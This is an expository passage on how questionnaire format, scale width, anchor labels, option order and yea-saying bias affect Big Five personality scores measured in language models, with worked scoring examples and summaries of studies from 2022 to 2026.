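# Likert, forced-choice and open-ended formats for measuring language model personality

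## Personality scores for language models and the three ways of asking

A personality questionnaire turns a respondent's answers about themselves into a score for each trait. Most questionnaires in current research cover the Big Five: openness to experience (roughly, curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (order and diligence), extraversion, agreeableness (warmth and consideration towards others) and neuroticism (proneness to worry, irritation and low mood). Since 2022 researchers have given such questionnaires to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and published their trait scores. The model can rate each statement on a scale, choose between statements, or reply in free text, and the same model can seem to have a rather different personality depending on the format.

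Researchers test models this way mostly for practical reasons. Companies train models towards a chosen character and publish descriptions of it, and users come to expect a particular model to behave in a particular way. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) lists everyday usability, safety assessment (such as whether a model leans towards risky choices) and research that uses models as stand-ins for human participants as areas where a stable profile would matter. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) proposed questionnaires as an auditing tool that could help predict toxic behaviour before a model goes into use. Gregory Serapio-García has since argued, in *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits* (St John's College, Cambridge), that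 there is little point in writing rules about model personality if nobody knows what the tests measure.

The earliest studies are now mainly of historical interest. In *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*, which first appeared in 2022, Jiang, Xu and colleagues used methods from human psychometrics (the science of psychological measurement) to evaluate machine behaviour in a standardised way. A year later, in *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?*, Song, Gupta and colleagues (2023) counted only three earlier studies of this kind. They doubted the approach because reversing the order of the answer options changed their models' scores. Those models had 1.5 to 30 billion parameters and were trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions, so the result is limited evidence about current systems.

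### From answers to a trait score

A questionnaire is made up of items, each a single statement or question. Studies of language models often take their items from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection of more than 3,000. These items are short phrases without a subject, such as "Worry about things" or "Am the life of the party", and researchers may add "I" or "You". One IPIP questionnaire has 50 items, ten for each of the Big Five traits. Serapio-García and colleagues used the IPIP-NEO, which has 300 items, and the Big Five Inventory, which has 44.

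The instructions to the 50-item version ask respondents to describe themselves "as you generally are now, not as you wish to be in the future", and to compare themselves with people they know of the same sex and roughly the same age. A language model has no such acquaintances, so the instrument fits it a little awkwardly.

An item's keying is the direction in which agreeing with it moves the trait score. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed because agreeing raises the score, and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed because agreeing lowers it. The keying depends on which end of the trait the questionnaire scores. The 50-item IPIP version scores emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism, so "Worry about things" is reverse-keyed there.

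To score a trait, the researcher first converts the answers to numbers that run in the same direction. The IPIP scoring rule gives a forward-keyed item 1 for "Very Inaccurate" up to 5 for "Very Accurate", and reverses these values for a reverse-keyed item. On a scale with K points, a rating of x on a reverse-keyed item becomes K + 1 − x. The IPIP rule then adds up the values. Serapio-García and colleagues averaged them instead, which keeps the score between 1 and 5 however many items the trait has.

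The table works through four items for two invented respondents, both answering on a five-point scale.

| Item | Keying for neuroticism | A's rating | A's scored value | B's rating | B's scored value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about things | forward | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Get stressed out easily | forward | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Am relaxed most of the time | reverse | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Seldom feel blue | reverse | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
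| Trait score (average) | | | 4.0 | | 3.0 |

Respondent A is fairly neurotic. Respondent B rated every statement "Moderately Accurate", including two that contradict each other, and still got an ordinary score in the middle of the scale. Song and colleagues observed that a language model that blindly picks a single option also gets a mean and standard deviation that look like a test result. B's score also depends on the mix of forward- and reverse-keyed items. Eight of the ten IPIP items for this trait are forward-keyed for neuroticism, so answering 4 to every item would produce a score of 3.6 on the full set.

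Psychologists judge a test by its reliability and its validity. Reliability is the consistency of the results across repetitions and across items that target the same trait. Validity is the extent to which the scores reflect the trait the test is meant to measure. A test can be reliable without being valid. For example, Serapio-García and colleagues note that a model may answer an agreeableness questionnaire consistently, yet its answers may reveal nothing about whether it behaves agreeably in other tasks. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2024) reviewed the early literature in *Self-assessment, Exhibition, and Recognition* and found it split on both reliability and validity. Some teams reported stable scores over thousands of runs, while others saw the answers change with the order of the options.

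### One statement in three formats

The item "Worry about things" is a convenient example because Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, gave it to nine models both as a single statement to rate and as one of a pair of statements, and published the prompts.

The rating version uses a Likert scale, on which the respondent judges each item alone by choosing from a set of ordered options. The prompt describes a character for the model to answer as and tells it how to approach the questionnaire (in one condition, honestly). It then presents the statement with seven options, from 1 for "Very Inaccurate" to 7 for "Very Accurate", and demands one integer and no other text. Five-point scales are just as familiar, and the number of points has effects of its own. A 6 means "Moderately Accurate", and because the item is forward-keyed,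 the 6 goes into the neuroticism score unchanged.

Getting that 6 takes some care, because a language model produces text that may not contain a usable number. Developers have also configured many chat models to decline questions about personal opinions and experiences. Wen and colleagues describe how researchers work around these problems by insisting on a bare number, assigning the model a role, or rephrasing the items in the third person plural. Researchers can then read off the answer in several ways.

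The simplest method is text matching, in which a short program searches the model's unconstrained reply for a valid option. Okada and colleagues accepted a reply if it contained the expected number of integers, all between 1 and 7. Otherwise, they sent the same prompt again, up to three more times, after which no failures remained.

Constrained generation prevents stray text. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token it could write next. Software can block every token except the answer options, such as "1" to "5", so the model can only choose one of them.

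Researchers with direct access to a model's output probabilities can score it without having it write an answer. They compare how probable each option is as a continuation of the prompt and record the most probable one. Serapio-García and colleagues did this for Google's PaLM models and used constrained generation for the other models, where access to the probabilities varied.

When the probability method compares option letters, a model may assign a higher probability to "A" whatever text stands beside it. Song and colleagues therefore also compared the probabilities of the option texts. Longer texts have lower probabilities because they contain more tokens, so they scored each option by the geometric mean of its token probabilities.

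Constrained generation and option probabilities always yield an answer, even from a model that would otherwise have refused or hedged, whereas text matching leaves the refusal visible. Serapio-García and colleagues chose option probabilities for reproducibility, but conceded that freely generated text might give a more realistic estimate of behaviour.

The extraction method can also vary within a study. Meyer and colleagues used constrained generation for 46 open models and text matching for ten proprietary ones, so any gap between the two groups in their data could be partly due to the extraction method. They also tried token probabilities on the open models, and their main finding held with both methods.

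The forced-choice version pairs "Worry about things" with "Have difficulty understanding abstract ideas", a reverse-keyed openness item, to form a block. In the simplest design, the model would pick the statement that describes it better and return its label. Okada and colleagues used graded forced choice, in which the model returns an integer from 1 (the left statement is much more accurate) to 7 (the right statement is much more accurate), with 4 for "About the same". They randomised which statement appeared on which side, so each response has to be matched back to the original order before scoring.

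The researchers paired these two statements because they sound about equally bad, so neither answer makes the respondent look much better than the other. Two language models had rated the social desirability of every statement from 1 to 9, and these two scored 2.70 and 2.63.

The reply is again a single integer, extracted as before, but it now shows how well one statement fits compared with the other. If the worry statement is on the left, a 2 means that worry fits moderately better than trouble with abstract ideas, but it doesn't show how well either fits. A respondent whom both statements describe perfectly and one whom neither describes at all should both answer 4. A researcher therefore cannot simply average the answers as on a rating scale. Counting how often each trait's statement is rated the better fit would give ipsative scores, which show only how one respondent's traits compare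 with one another, so Okada and colleagues used a statistical model instead.

The open-ended version has no standard wording. A researcher might ask, "You will hear tomorrow whether an important application succeeded. How do you spend the evening?" The model might answer with a paragraph about rereading the application at midnight, or about cooking dinner and sleeping well. Because the answer contains no option to extract, a person or a program has to read it and judge how much neuroticism it expresses.

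Wen and colleagues found that researchers score open-ended text in several ways. Some run it through an automatic classifier, some count words in psychologically relevant categories, and others ask human readers to rate short essays. A language model can also rate the text, as an LLM judge. In each case, the rater's own tendencies affect the score.

Serapio-García and colleagues raised another objection to turning questionnaire items into interviews. Even in people, questionnaires and structured interviews on the same trait can give different results. A model may also respond differently when the prompt includes an interviewer, and if the whole transcript stays in the context, each answer depends on the ones before it.

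### Two senses of "forced choice"

Many papers on language models call any closed list of options "forced choice", a definition that would include even the seven-point rating above. For example, the "forced-choice" task in *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) has GPT-5.4, in character, select one of three listed strategies for handling emotion. A check with 1-to-5 ratings of each strategy gave largely the same correlations with the Big Five. This result is useful for understanding selection from a list, but it has no direct bearing on forced-choice questionnaires because the model never weighed one personality statement against another in the strategy task.

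In this report, as in psychometrics, forced choice refers only to formats in which the respondent compares two or more statements and chooses or ranks them. The claimed advantage of forced choice is that it makes flattering answers harder to give. That advantage depends on the comparison, so requiring a model to pick a number does not provide it.

### What can distort a score, and what it describes

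Two distortions recur in this research. Directional response bias is a tendency to choose one end of the scale, or one labelled option, whatever the item says, as Respondent B does in the table. Socially desirable responding means giving answers that make a good impression instead of accurate ones. A model that does this would deny that it worries and affirm that it keeps its cool.

Mixed keying can separate a real trait from a directional bias, but not from flattering answers. As Meyer and colleagues explain, a real trait moves the ratings of forward- and reverse-keyed items in opposite directions, while a directional bias moves them in the same direction. Flattering answers also move the ratings in opposite directions, so they are consistent with one another and, on a rating scale, look exactly like the answers of a calm respondent.

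Even a score free of both distortions would mean less than the word "personality" suggests. Okada and colleagues interpret their scores as response tendencies under standardised prompts, and explicitly not as evidence of human-like inner dispositions. Meyer and colleagues leave open whether models have stable dispositions at all, and warn against concluding too quickly that there is nothing to measure. They point out that an item like "I like to go to parties" presupposes a body and a will, which a language model lacks or at least does not obviously have, so a strange profile could come from the questionnaire.

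A reported neuroticism score of 3.6 therefore means only that the model's scored replies averaged 3.6 with a particular prompt, response format and method of extracting answers. Changing any of the three could change the score. The items may also have appeared in the model's training text, since the questionnaires are freely available. For these reasons, *FATE-5* (2026), a paper on adjusting Big Five traits in generated text, argues for measuring with several instruments and question formats.

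## How many points a rating scale has, and how the points are labelled

Suppose a researcher gives a model the item "Worry about things" with five options, from 1 for "Very Inaccurate" to 5 for "Very Accurate", and the model replies "4". That 4 goes into the average for neuroticism. The researcher has already chosen how many points to offer, which anchors to use (the words or numbers attached to the points), whether the numbers go below zero, and which end of the scale to list first. Readers of the final score seldom notice these choices, but any of them can affect the model's reply. The number of points also affects the score arithmetically.

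### Converting between scales of different widths

Comparing a five-point score with a seven-point score requires a common unit. For a scale that runs from 1 to k, the usual conversion of a rating x is

(x − 1) / (k − 1)

which turns the lowest option into 0 and the highest into 1. A 4 on a five-point scale becomes 3/4, or 0.75. A seven-point scale has no option at 0.75. A 5 becomes 4/6, or 0.67, and a 6 becomes 5/6, or 0.83, so a model whose judgment of the statement has not changed at all still has to move up or down by 0.08. For a scale that runs from a to b, the formula is (x − a) / (b − a), which also handles scales that start at zero or below.

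The table shows what happens to a judgment of 0.75 on several scales if the respondent picks the nearest option.

| Scale | Nearest option | Rescaled value | Converted back to 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 4 | 0.75 | 4.00 |
| −2 to +2 | +1 | 0.75 | 4.00 |
| 1 to 6 | 5 | 0.80 | 4.20 |
| 1 to 7 | 5 or 6 | 0.67 or 0.83 | 3.67 or 4.33 |
| 0 to 10 | 7 or 8 | 0.70 or 0.80 | 3.80 or 4.20 |
| 0 to 20 | 15 | 0.75 | 4.00 |

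A third of a point is larger than it sounds, because people's scores on these questionnaires do not vary much. *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (Huang, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) cites human standard deviations of 0.7 to 0.9 for the five traits of the Big Five Inventory, so a third of a point is roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations.

When a model's answer falls between two points on the scale, it has to round, and the rounding errors on single items can cancel out or add up over a whole trait. If the model always picks the higher number, it rates both forward- and reverse-keyed items too high, and the errors cancel out after reverse scoring. If it always picks the more extreme option, a fairly neurotic profile scores as more neurotic on both kinds of item, and the errors add up.

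Averaging repeated answers to an item can recover detail that a single answer loses. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) gave each item to the model 30 times at temperature 1.0, a setting at which the model samples its answers according to their probabilities, and took the mean. A model that answered 5 half the time and 6 half the time on a seven-point scale would then score 0.75 when the scale is converted to run from 0 to 1. For the seven models whose token probabilities were accessible, the mean of the sampled answers agreed almost perfectly (r = .999) with the average weighted by those probabilities. Repetition only helps if the model spreads its probability over neighbouring options, so a model that nearly always writes 6 would still score about 0.83.

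The same researchers kept five labelled points for these ratings because they also administered the Big Five Inventory, which has five. With a different number of points, they could not have told whether a difference between the two questionnaires came from the questions or from the response format. They also wanted a neutral midpoint for items on which a model has no consistent tendency. Scales with an even number of points have no midpoint, so on a six-point scale scored from 0 to 1, a neutral respondent has to choose between 0.4 and 0.6. *QSTN* (2025), a software framework for giving questionnaires to language models, can add or remove the midpoint automatically, which makes it easy to check how much a result depends on it.

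### How many points suit people

Psychologists have studied the best number of points for a rating scale for most of a century without agreeing on one. Sun, Schmidt and Henry (2025), in *Don't Let Your Likert Scales Grow Up To Be Visual Analog Scales*, review recommendations that range from four points to more than twenty. Champney and Marshall argued in 1939 for 18 to 24. Preston and Colman (2000) found that seven points worked best and that reliability tended to fall beyond ten. Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008) used simulated data and put the optimum between four and seven.

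Some of this research compared ordinary ratings on personality questionnaires with a visual analogue scale, usually a slider that records a number from 0 to 100. According to Sun and colleagues, Simms and colleagues (2019) found that a slider version of the Big Five Inventory did worse than a six-option version on several measures of validity. Kuhlmann, Dantlgraber and Reips (2017) found the two formats largely equivalent for personality traits. Haslbeck and colleagues (2024) found evidence in favour of the slider in a study where people reported their moods six times a day for two weeks. Slider ratings correlated more strongly with measures of psychopathology than seven-point ratings did.

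Sun and colleagues used a simulation to try to explain the disagreement. They gave each simulated person a true trait level, added random error, and sorted the result into between 2 and 100 categories with evenly spaced cut-offs. Then they checked how well the recorded answers reproduced the ranking of the true levels. When the error was the same for every number of categories, accuracy rose steeply up to about four to six categories, levelled off somewhere between five and ten, and did not fall afterwards. When the error grew with the number of categories, accuracy peaked at seven categories if the error grew slowly, five if it grew at a medium rate, and four if it grew fast.

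They think it is more realistic to assume that people's error grows with the number of points. Someone can reliably tell 1 from 2 on a five-point scale, but probably not on a hundred-point scale, and long scales are also tiring. Neither reason fully applies to a language model, which does not get tired and has all the options in its prompt. The four to seven points that are often best for people may therefore not be best for models, which also have a difficulty with numbers that people may not share.

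### Why some numbers attract a model's answers

A model writes its rating as a token, and some number tokens are much more common than others in the text that models learn from. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, suggest that this helps explain why models use only a few of the available numbers when they report confidence. They had six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer questions that tested general knowledge, mathematical reasoning and resistance to common misconceptions, and then state their confidence in each answer as an integer from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible numbers, and its three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 in 68% of cases, and only 79% of those answers were correct.

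Dai and Wang then tried scales with unusual limits. On a scale from 0 to 73, multiples of five made up 71% to 83% of the reports, although only 15 of the 74 numbers are multiples of five. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of the reports fell well outside the permitted range. Even shortening the scale from 0–100 to 0–97 made every model's confidence reports slightly less informative. The models therefore adapted only partly to the stated range. Token frequency remains a hypothesis for why models prefer round numbers, since people also tend to state their confidence in round numbers, and a model could have learned the habit from them.

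The experiment also compared five scale widths: 0–5, 0–10, 0–20, 0–50 and 0–100. It measured metacognitive efficiency, which is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, given its accuracy. A value of 1 means confidence captures all the available information. The 0–20 scale was best for all six models and for a seventh, smaller model that the researchers added for this comparison. GPT-5.2 scored 0.95 on it and 0.92 on the usual 0–100 scale, while LLaMA-4-Maverick scored 0.89 and 0.82. The 0–5 scale was worst for every model.

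These results concern confidence reports, so they don't justify putting a Big Five questionnaire on a 0–20 scale. Researchers can test which scale gives the most informative confidence reports by checking them against whether each answer was correct, but a neuroticism rating has no correct answer to check against. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which covers six benchmarks, found that LLM judges agreed with human raters most closely on a 0–5 scale and least closely on a 0–10 scale. The 0–5 scale came last in the confidence study and first in this one, which suggests that the best width depends on the purpose of the rating.

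Five- and seven-point personality scales contain no round numbers, so a model's tendency to choose round numbers hardly affects its answers. It could still choose the endpoints, or digits it often writes, more than other ratings. On a 0–10 scale, if a model writes numbers digit by digit, "1" and "10" start with the same token, so a researcher who compares only first-token probabilities cannot tell the second-lowest rating from the highest.

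### Range and sign in the scoring of texts

Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, varied the scale more systematically. They had five recent models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, score news sentences for political leaning, film reviews for sentiment and online comments for toxicity, 11,700 texts in total. Each model used 16 scales. The scales had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, allowed integers only or any number in the range, and were either unsigned (such as 1 to 5) or signed (centred on zero, such as −2 to +2). The researchers converted every score to a range from 0 to 1 and compared only scales that differed in one respect.

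Changing the number of points moved a text's score by 0.098 on average and put 18% of the texts into a different third of the range. Changing the sign moved scores by 0.085 and put 20% into a different third. On integer scales, which personality questionnaires use, changing the number of points moved scores more, by 0.128.

Some of this is rounding. If a model's underlying judgments were spread evenly between 0 and 1, rounding them to three points would shift them by 0.125 on average, and rounding to 21 points by about 0.013. When Jo and colleagues switched between the any-number and integer versions of the same scale, scores moved by 0.146 on three points and 0.078 on 21 points. Rounding could therefore explain most of the shift on the short scale but only about a sixth of it on the long one. The rest means the models scored the same text noticeably differently. Ordinary variation between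 runs may account for part of that, because the models sampled their answers.

The effect of signed scales cannot come from rounding, since 1 to 5 and −2 to +2 have the same five positions after conversion. It was strongest for toxicity, which runs from none to a great deal, whereas political leaning and sentiment run between two opposites. Jo and colleagues report that on signed scales models appeared to use 0 for "not toxic", and that the models put many more texts into the high-toxicity category. Using 0 this way would raise the scores, because a 0 on a signed scale converts to 0.5. A harmless comment would then end up in the middle of the range, and a mildly rude one could reach the top third. Toxicity was the only construct of this kind in the experiment, so the researchers could not rule out other differences between the tasks as the cause.

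The sign of the numbers affects people's answers too. Jo and colleagues cite an experiment by Schwarz and colleagues (1991) in which respondents chose the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from −5 to +5 than when it ran from 0 to 10, with the same words at the ends. Respondents seemed to read a negative number as the opposite of the quality and a zero as its absence. On a personality item about worry, the lowest point would then mean "I am serene" on the first scale and "I don't worry" on the second.

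Personality questionnaires normally use positive numbers, so the effect of negative numbers matters mainly to researchers who redesign the scale. A scale from "Very Inaccurate" to "Very Accurate" with a neutral midpoint also resembles the sentiment task, in which any single design change moved only 8% to 10% of texts into another category, compared with 29% to 40% for toxicity. This is a reason to expect a modest effect, but it still has to be tested on personality items. More detailed instructions are unlikely to make scores much less sensitive to the scale. When Jo and colleagues gave the models a scoring guide for each construct, the sensitivity stayed about the same. More extensive reasoning before the answer reduced it slightly in the three open models.

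### Words, numbers and letters as anchors

One way to avoid a model's bias towards particular numbers is to label the points only with phrases. The questionnaire prompt in *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality* (2025) offers phrases from "disagree strongly with the statement" to "agree strongly with the statement", and the researcher converts the chosen phrase into a number afterwards. But phrases can cause other problems. The middle option in that prompt reads "agree nor disagree with the statement", apparently with a missing "neither", and it is hard to know how a model interprets it.

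*Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators* (2025) likewise presents the options without numbers or letters, because earlier studies had found models less sensitive to the prompt that way. *Augmenting Dialog with Think-Aloud Utterances for Modeling Individual Personality Traits by LLM* (2025) instead describes a seven-point Big Five test in eight versions, which vary whether the labels are numbers or letters, which end of the scale comes first, and whether the question comes before or after the options. If one version favours a particular answer, the others should dilute the effect.

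Averaging over the eight versions assumes that their distortions differ and roughly cancel out. A distortion that all eight share, such as a tendency to choose the most extreme option, would remain in the average.

### Which end of the scale comes first

The order in which a prompt lists the options was the first of these problems to attract attention. In 2023, Song and colleagues proposed that a test is reliable only if reversing the options leaves the answers unchanged, as studies had found it does for human respondents. The models they tested did not meet this condition, sometimes by a wide margin. GPT-NeoX-20B, for example, scored 3.60 for neuroticism with the options in their original order and 2.38 with them reversed.

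With lettered options, GPT-NeoX-20B chose "Very Accurate" for 99% of the items, and OPT-30B chose "Moderately Inaccurate" for 93%. When Song and colleagues removed the letters and compared the probabilities of the option texts, the order of the options no longer mattered much, but only because each model now gave practically the same answer to every item. The models chose the same option when the researchers replaced the statement with a blank, so the prompt template, rather than the statement, had determined the answer.

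Early models ignored the statement they were asked to rate. Song and colleagues tried to correct for this by dividing each option's probability by its probability when the statement was left blank. The answers became more varied, but reversing the options still changed the scores. Current chatbots may not ignore the statement in this way, but the blank-item check is still quick and useful.

Those models still showed order effects. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), a study of how well models can stand in for demographic groups in surveys, reversed the answer scale in half of the samples and converted those replies back to the original direction. The average answer differed between the two orders by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would be 0.8 of a point on a five-point scale. For a model prompted to answer as respondents from the Middle East, for example, the mean was 0.46 in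 one order and 0.25 in the other. The models tended to choose options that came later in the list. People show order effects too, but the paper describes them as generally modest.

The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and average the two answers, as in the item validation study mentioned above. This removes a constant preference for early or late options. However, a model that answers 5 in one order and 1 in the other gets an average of 3, which looks like a neutral answer. The gap between the two orders is therefore worth publishing along with the average.

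### Tests on personality scores themselves

The most direct evidence on personality comes from Huang and colleagues, who gave four models 2,500 versions each of the Big Five Inventory. The versions combined five sets of instructions, five wordings of the items, ten languages, five kinds of label (upper- and lower-case letters, upper- and lower-case Roman numerals, and ordinary numerals) and both directions of the scale. They set the temperature to zero and had the models rate 17 to 27 items at a time.

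Labelling the scale points with ordinary numerals lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's average extraversion score by 0.14 and its openness score by 0.12, compared with the other four kinds of label. The other trait scores changed by 0.06 or less. Listing strong agreement first raised conscientiousness by 0.16 and agreeableness by 0.13, and lowered neuroticism by 0.14. By comparison, rewording the items changed extraversion by up to 0.29.

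These effects are much smaller than the 0.8-point effect in the survey study, but the two are not strictly comparable, because mixed keying in a trait score partly cancels a general pull towards one end of the scale.

The averages also hide 77 of the 2,500 versions, about 3%, in which the personality profile of GPT-3.5-Turbo was far from all the others. Nearly all of these versions were in Arabic or Chinese, used ordinary numerals and listed the scale in descending order, so that 1 stood for strong agreement. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model had trouble connecting the numbers with their descriptions in these languages. If a model assumed that higher numbers meant more agreement, such a scale would reverse its profile.

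Huang and colleagues conclude that the models answer the questionnaire with satisfactory consistency. Their figures support this better for GPT-3.5-Turbo than for GPT-4-Turbo. Across the versions of the questionnaire, the standard deviation of the scores was about 0.4 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and between 0.72 and 0.87 for GPT-4-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo's scores therefore varied about as much between versions as scores on the same traits vary between people (about 0.7 to 0.9). Language and wording also contributed to this spread, so it is unclear how much came from the labels and the direction of the scale. All four models are now at least two years old.

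Huang and colleagues used five points in every version. A search found no studies that gave models the same personality items on scales with different numbers of points. *FATE-5* cites Li and colleagues (2025) as evidence that the response format can substantially change a model's trait estimates, but that study compared rating scales with forced choice, not rating scales with different numbers of points.

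A researcher could easily run the missing experiment by giving current models the 44 items of the Big Five Inventory on five, seven and eleven points, listing the options in both directions, sampling each answer many times and converting the averages to a common scale. If the number of points affected scores only through rounding, repeated sampling should bring the three sets of scores close together, at least for models whose answers vary. Any remaining gap would mean that the models respond to the numbers themselves. Until then, a difference of up to a third of a point between one study's five-point score and another's seven-point score could be due to the conversion alone.

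## Answering toward one end of the scale whatever the item says

A bias toward one end of the scale cancels out of a trait score when half of the items are reverse-keyed, but it remains visible in the raw ratings. Meyer and colleagues used this to ask whether language models with different personality scores differ in the trait or only in how readily they pick high numbers.

### Separating the trait from the bias

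They assume that each answer is a sum of four parts:

answer = midpoint + keying × (trait − midpoint) + bias + noise

On a five-point scale the midpoint is 3. Keying is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The trait is the respondent's true level, on the same scale as the answers. The bias is a constant that the respondent adds to every answer, positive for yea-saying and negative for nay-saying. The noise averages out over many items.

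Before reverse scoring, the average rating is then trait + bias on the forward-keyed items and 6 − trait + bias on the reverse-keyed items. If respondents differ only in the trait, those with a higher forward mean have a lower reverse mean, so the two means correlate negatively. If they differ only in bias, the two means rise and fall together, so they correlate positively.

Real groups differ in both. The covariance of the two means equals the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait, so its sign shows which is larger. Once the noise has averaged out, each mean has a variance equal to the sum of the two, which gives a correlation r of

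r = (bias variance − trait variance) / (bias variance + trait variance)

The share of the differences between respondents that comes from bias is then (1 + r) / 2. A correlation of −1 means none of the differences come from bias, 0 means half do, and +1 means all do.

The same two averages also yield estimates for a single respondent:

trait = midpoint + (forward mean − reverse mean) / 2

bias = (forward mean + reverse mean) / 2 − midpoint

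Suppose a model's ratings for neuroticism average 4.2 on the forward-keyed items and 3.6 on the reverse-keyed items. The trait estimate is 3 + 0.3 = 3.3, and the bias is 3.9 − 3 = +0.9. The model scores only slightly above the midpoint on neuroticism, but its ratings are almost a full point too high on average. Respondent B from the opening table, who answered 4 throughout, has a trait estimate of 3.0 and a bias of +1.0. Respondent A has a trait estimate of 4.0 and a bias of +0.5, so even the more believable profile contains some yea-saying.

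The equation is inaccurate near the ends of the scale. A respondent with a trait of 4.8 and a bias of +0.9 should average 5.7 on the forward-keyed items, but the scale stops at 5. The estimated trait and bias would be about 4.45 and +0.55, both too low. Meyer and colleagues also left out any preference for extreme answers or for the midpoint, so a respondent who marks 3 every time appears to have an average trait and no bias.

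### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

The study treated each of 56 models as one respondent. The 46 open models had 1 to 70 billion parameters. The ten proprietary models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI, and the researchers queried them in April and May 2026. Every model answered the 300 items of the IPIP-NEO at temperature zero, with each item in a fresh chat. The models also completed 24 questionnaires, subscales and decision tasks about risk-taking. This makes 29 instruments if each Big Five trait counts as one. The human data came from earlier studies, with 20,993 respondents for the personality inventory and 1,507 for the risk instruments.

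Among people, the correlation between the forward and reverse means ranged from −0.69 (agreeableness) to −0.82 (neuroticism). Among models, it was always positive, from +0.61 (agreeableness) to +0.81 (extraversion). By the formula above, bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the variation between models and 9% to 16% of the variation between people.

Five small or mid-sized models had given the same number for every item. Without them, the correlations fell only to between +0.55 and +0.74. Misread negations also seem to explain little of the pattern. Negations are common in reverse-keyed items, but leaving out the reverse-keyed items that contain one changed the correlations by no more than 0.08.

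### What capability changes

Larger models were not clearly less biased. Among the 46 open models, the size of the bias correlated only weakly with parameter count (−0.14 to −0.25, depending on the trait), and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

The proprietary models did better. Their median bias matched that of the human respondents for agreeableness and conscientiousness, but was about twice as large for openness and extraversion. The human figure includes individual respondents' careless mistakes. When Meyer and colleagues removed these by comparing the models with the average person instead, the proprietary models were consistently more biased. The study included only ten proprietary models, so the researchers treated their results as descriptive.

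Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave the 50-item IPIP questionnaire to three models and computed an "agree bias", the average scored value of the forward-keyed items minus that of the reverse-keyed items. In the notation used here, that is (trait + bias) − (trait − bias), or twice the bias. They found an agree bias of 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which is a bias of +0.3 and +0.75 on the same scale as above. GPT-4's agree bias was larger than that of 89% of the roughly one million people in their comparison sample.

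All three of those models leaned towards agreement. The 56 models in the newer study leaned in both directions, which is why Meyer and colleagues doubt that training models to please users explains the bias. They did not test models before that training, so its contribution is still unknown.

### Why a biased test can look reliable

Psychologists often judge a questionnaire by its internal consistency, or how strongly the items for one trait correlate after reverse scoring. The usual index, Cronbach's alpha, rises with the average correlation between items and with the number of items. A ten-item scale with an average correlation of 0.61 has an alpha of 0.94, which most researchers consider excellent.

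Bias alone can produce a high consistency figure. A respondent who tends to agree with items scores higher on forward-keyed items and, after reverse scoring, lower on reverse-keyed ones. The trait makes all the items correlate positively, while the bias raises the correlation between items keyed in the same direction and lowers it between items keyed in opposite directions. If all items are forward-keyed, the bias therefore adds to the measured consistency. Reverse-keying half of them makes its effects roughly cancel, leaving only the consistency due to the trait.

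Meyer and colleagues define an instrument's response orthogonality as the share of items on which trait and bias pull in opposite directions. In practice, this is the share of reverse-keyed items, and an instrument is fully orthogonal when half its items are reverse-keyed. Across the 29 instruments, this share correlated at −0.95 with the average inter-item correlation in models, compared with −0.41 in people. Instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items had an average inter-item correlation of 0.61 and alphas from 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was about zero, and one behavioural task had an alpha of −0.52.

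The pattern held in all ten combinations of prompting conditions tested, with correlations from −0.83 to −0.95. The conditions included reading off the token probabilities, showing the model its earlier answers, and reversing the order of the answer options.

The instruments being compared differ in content as well as keying, though. Twenty-four of the 29 measure risk-taking. All five personality instruments have between 40% and 60% reverse-keyed items, so the unbalanced end of the trend comes entirely from the risk instruments. The positive correlations between forward and reverse means in the personality data also support the same conclusion.

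### Making a profile by choosing items

The equation also shows how much bias ends up in an ordinary trait score. If p is the share of reverse-keyed items, then

score = trait + (1 − 2p) × bias

The model with a trait of 3.3 and a bias of +0.9 would score 4.2 on a questionnaire with only forward-keyed items and 2.4 on one with only reverse-keyed items. A researcher could therefore make it look anxious or calm just by choosing the items. The 50-item IPIP questionnaire has ten neuroticism items, two of them reverse-keyed. With that mix, 60% of the bias would remain in the score, and the model would get 3.84.

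Meyer and colleagues compared profiles built only from forward items with profiles built only from reverse items, using the 14 instruments that had enough of both. They combined each respondent's bias across these instruments into one number, which was 0.09 for the average person and ranged from 0.15 to 0.99 for the models. Proprietary models averaged 0.23 and open models 0.48. Even the profiles of Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 changed noticeably depending on which items were used.

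The average bias was 0.51 on the risk instruments and 0.30 on the personality inventory. The researchers suggest that the models may have seen more material about personality tests, including typical answers, during training.

### Bias towards a labelled option

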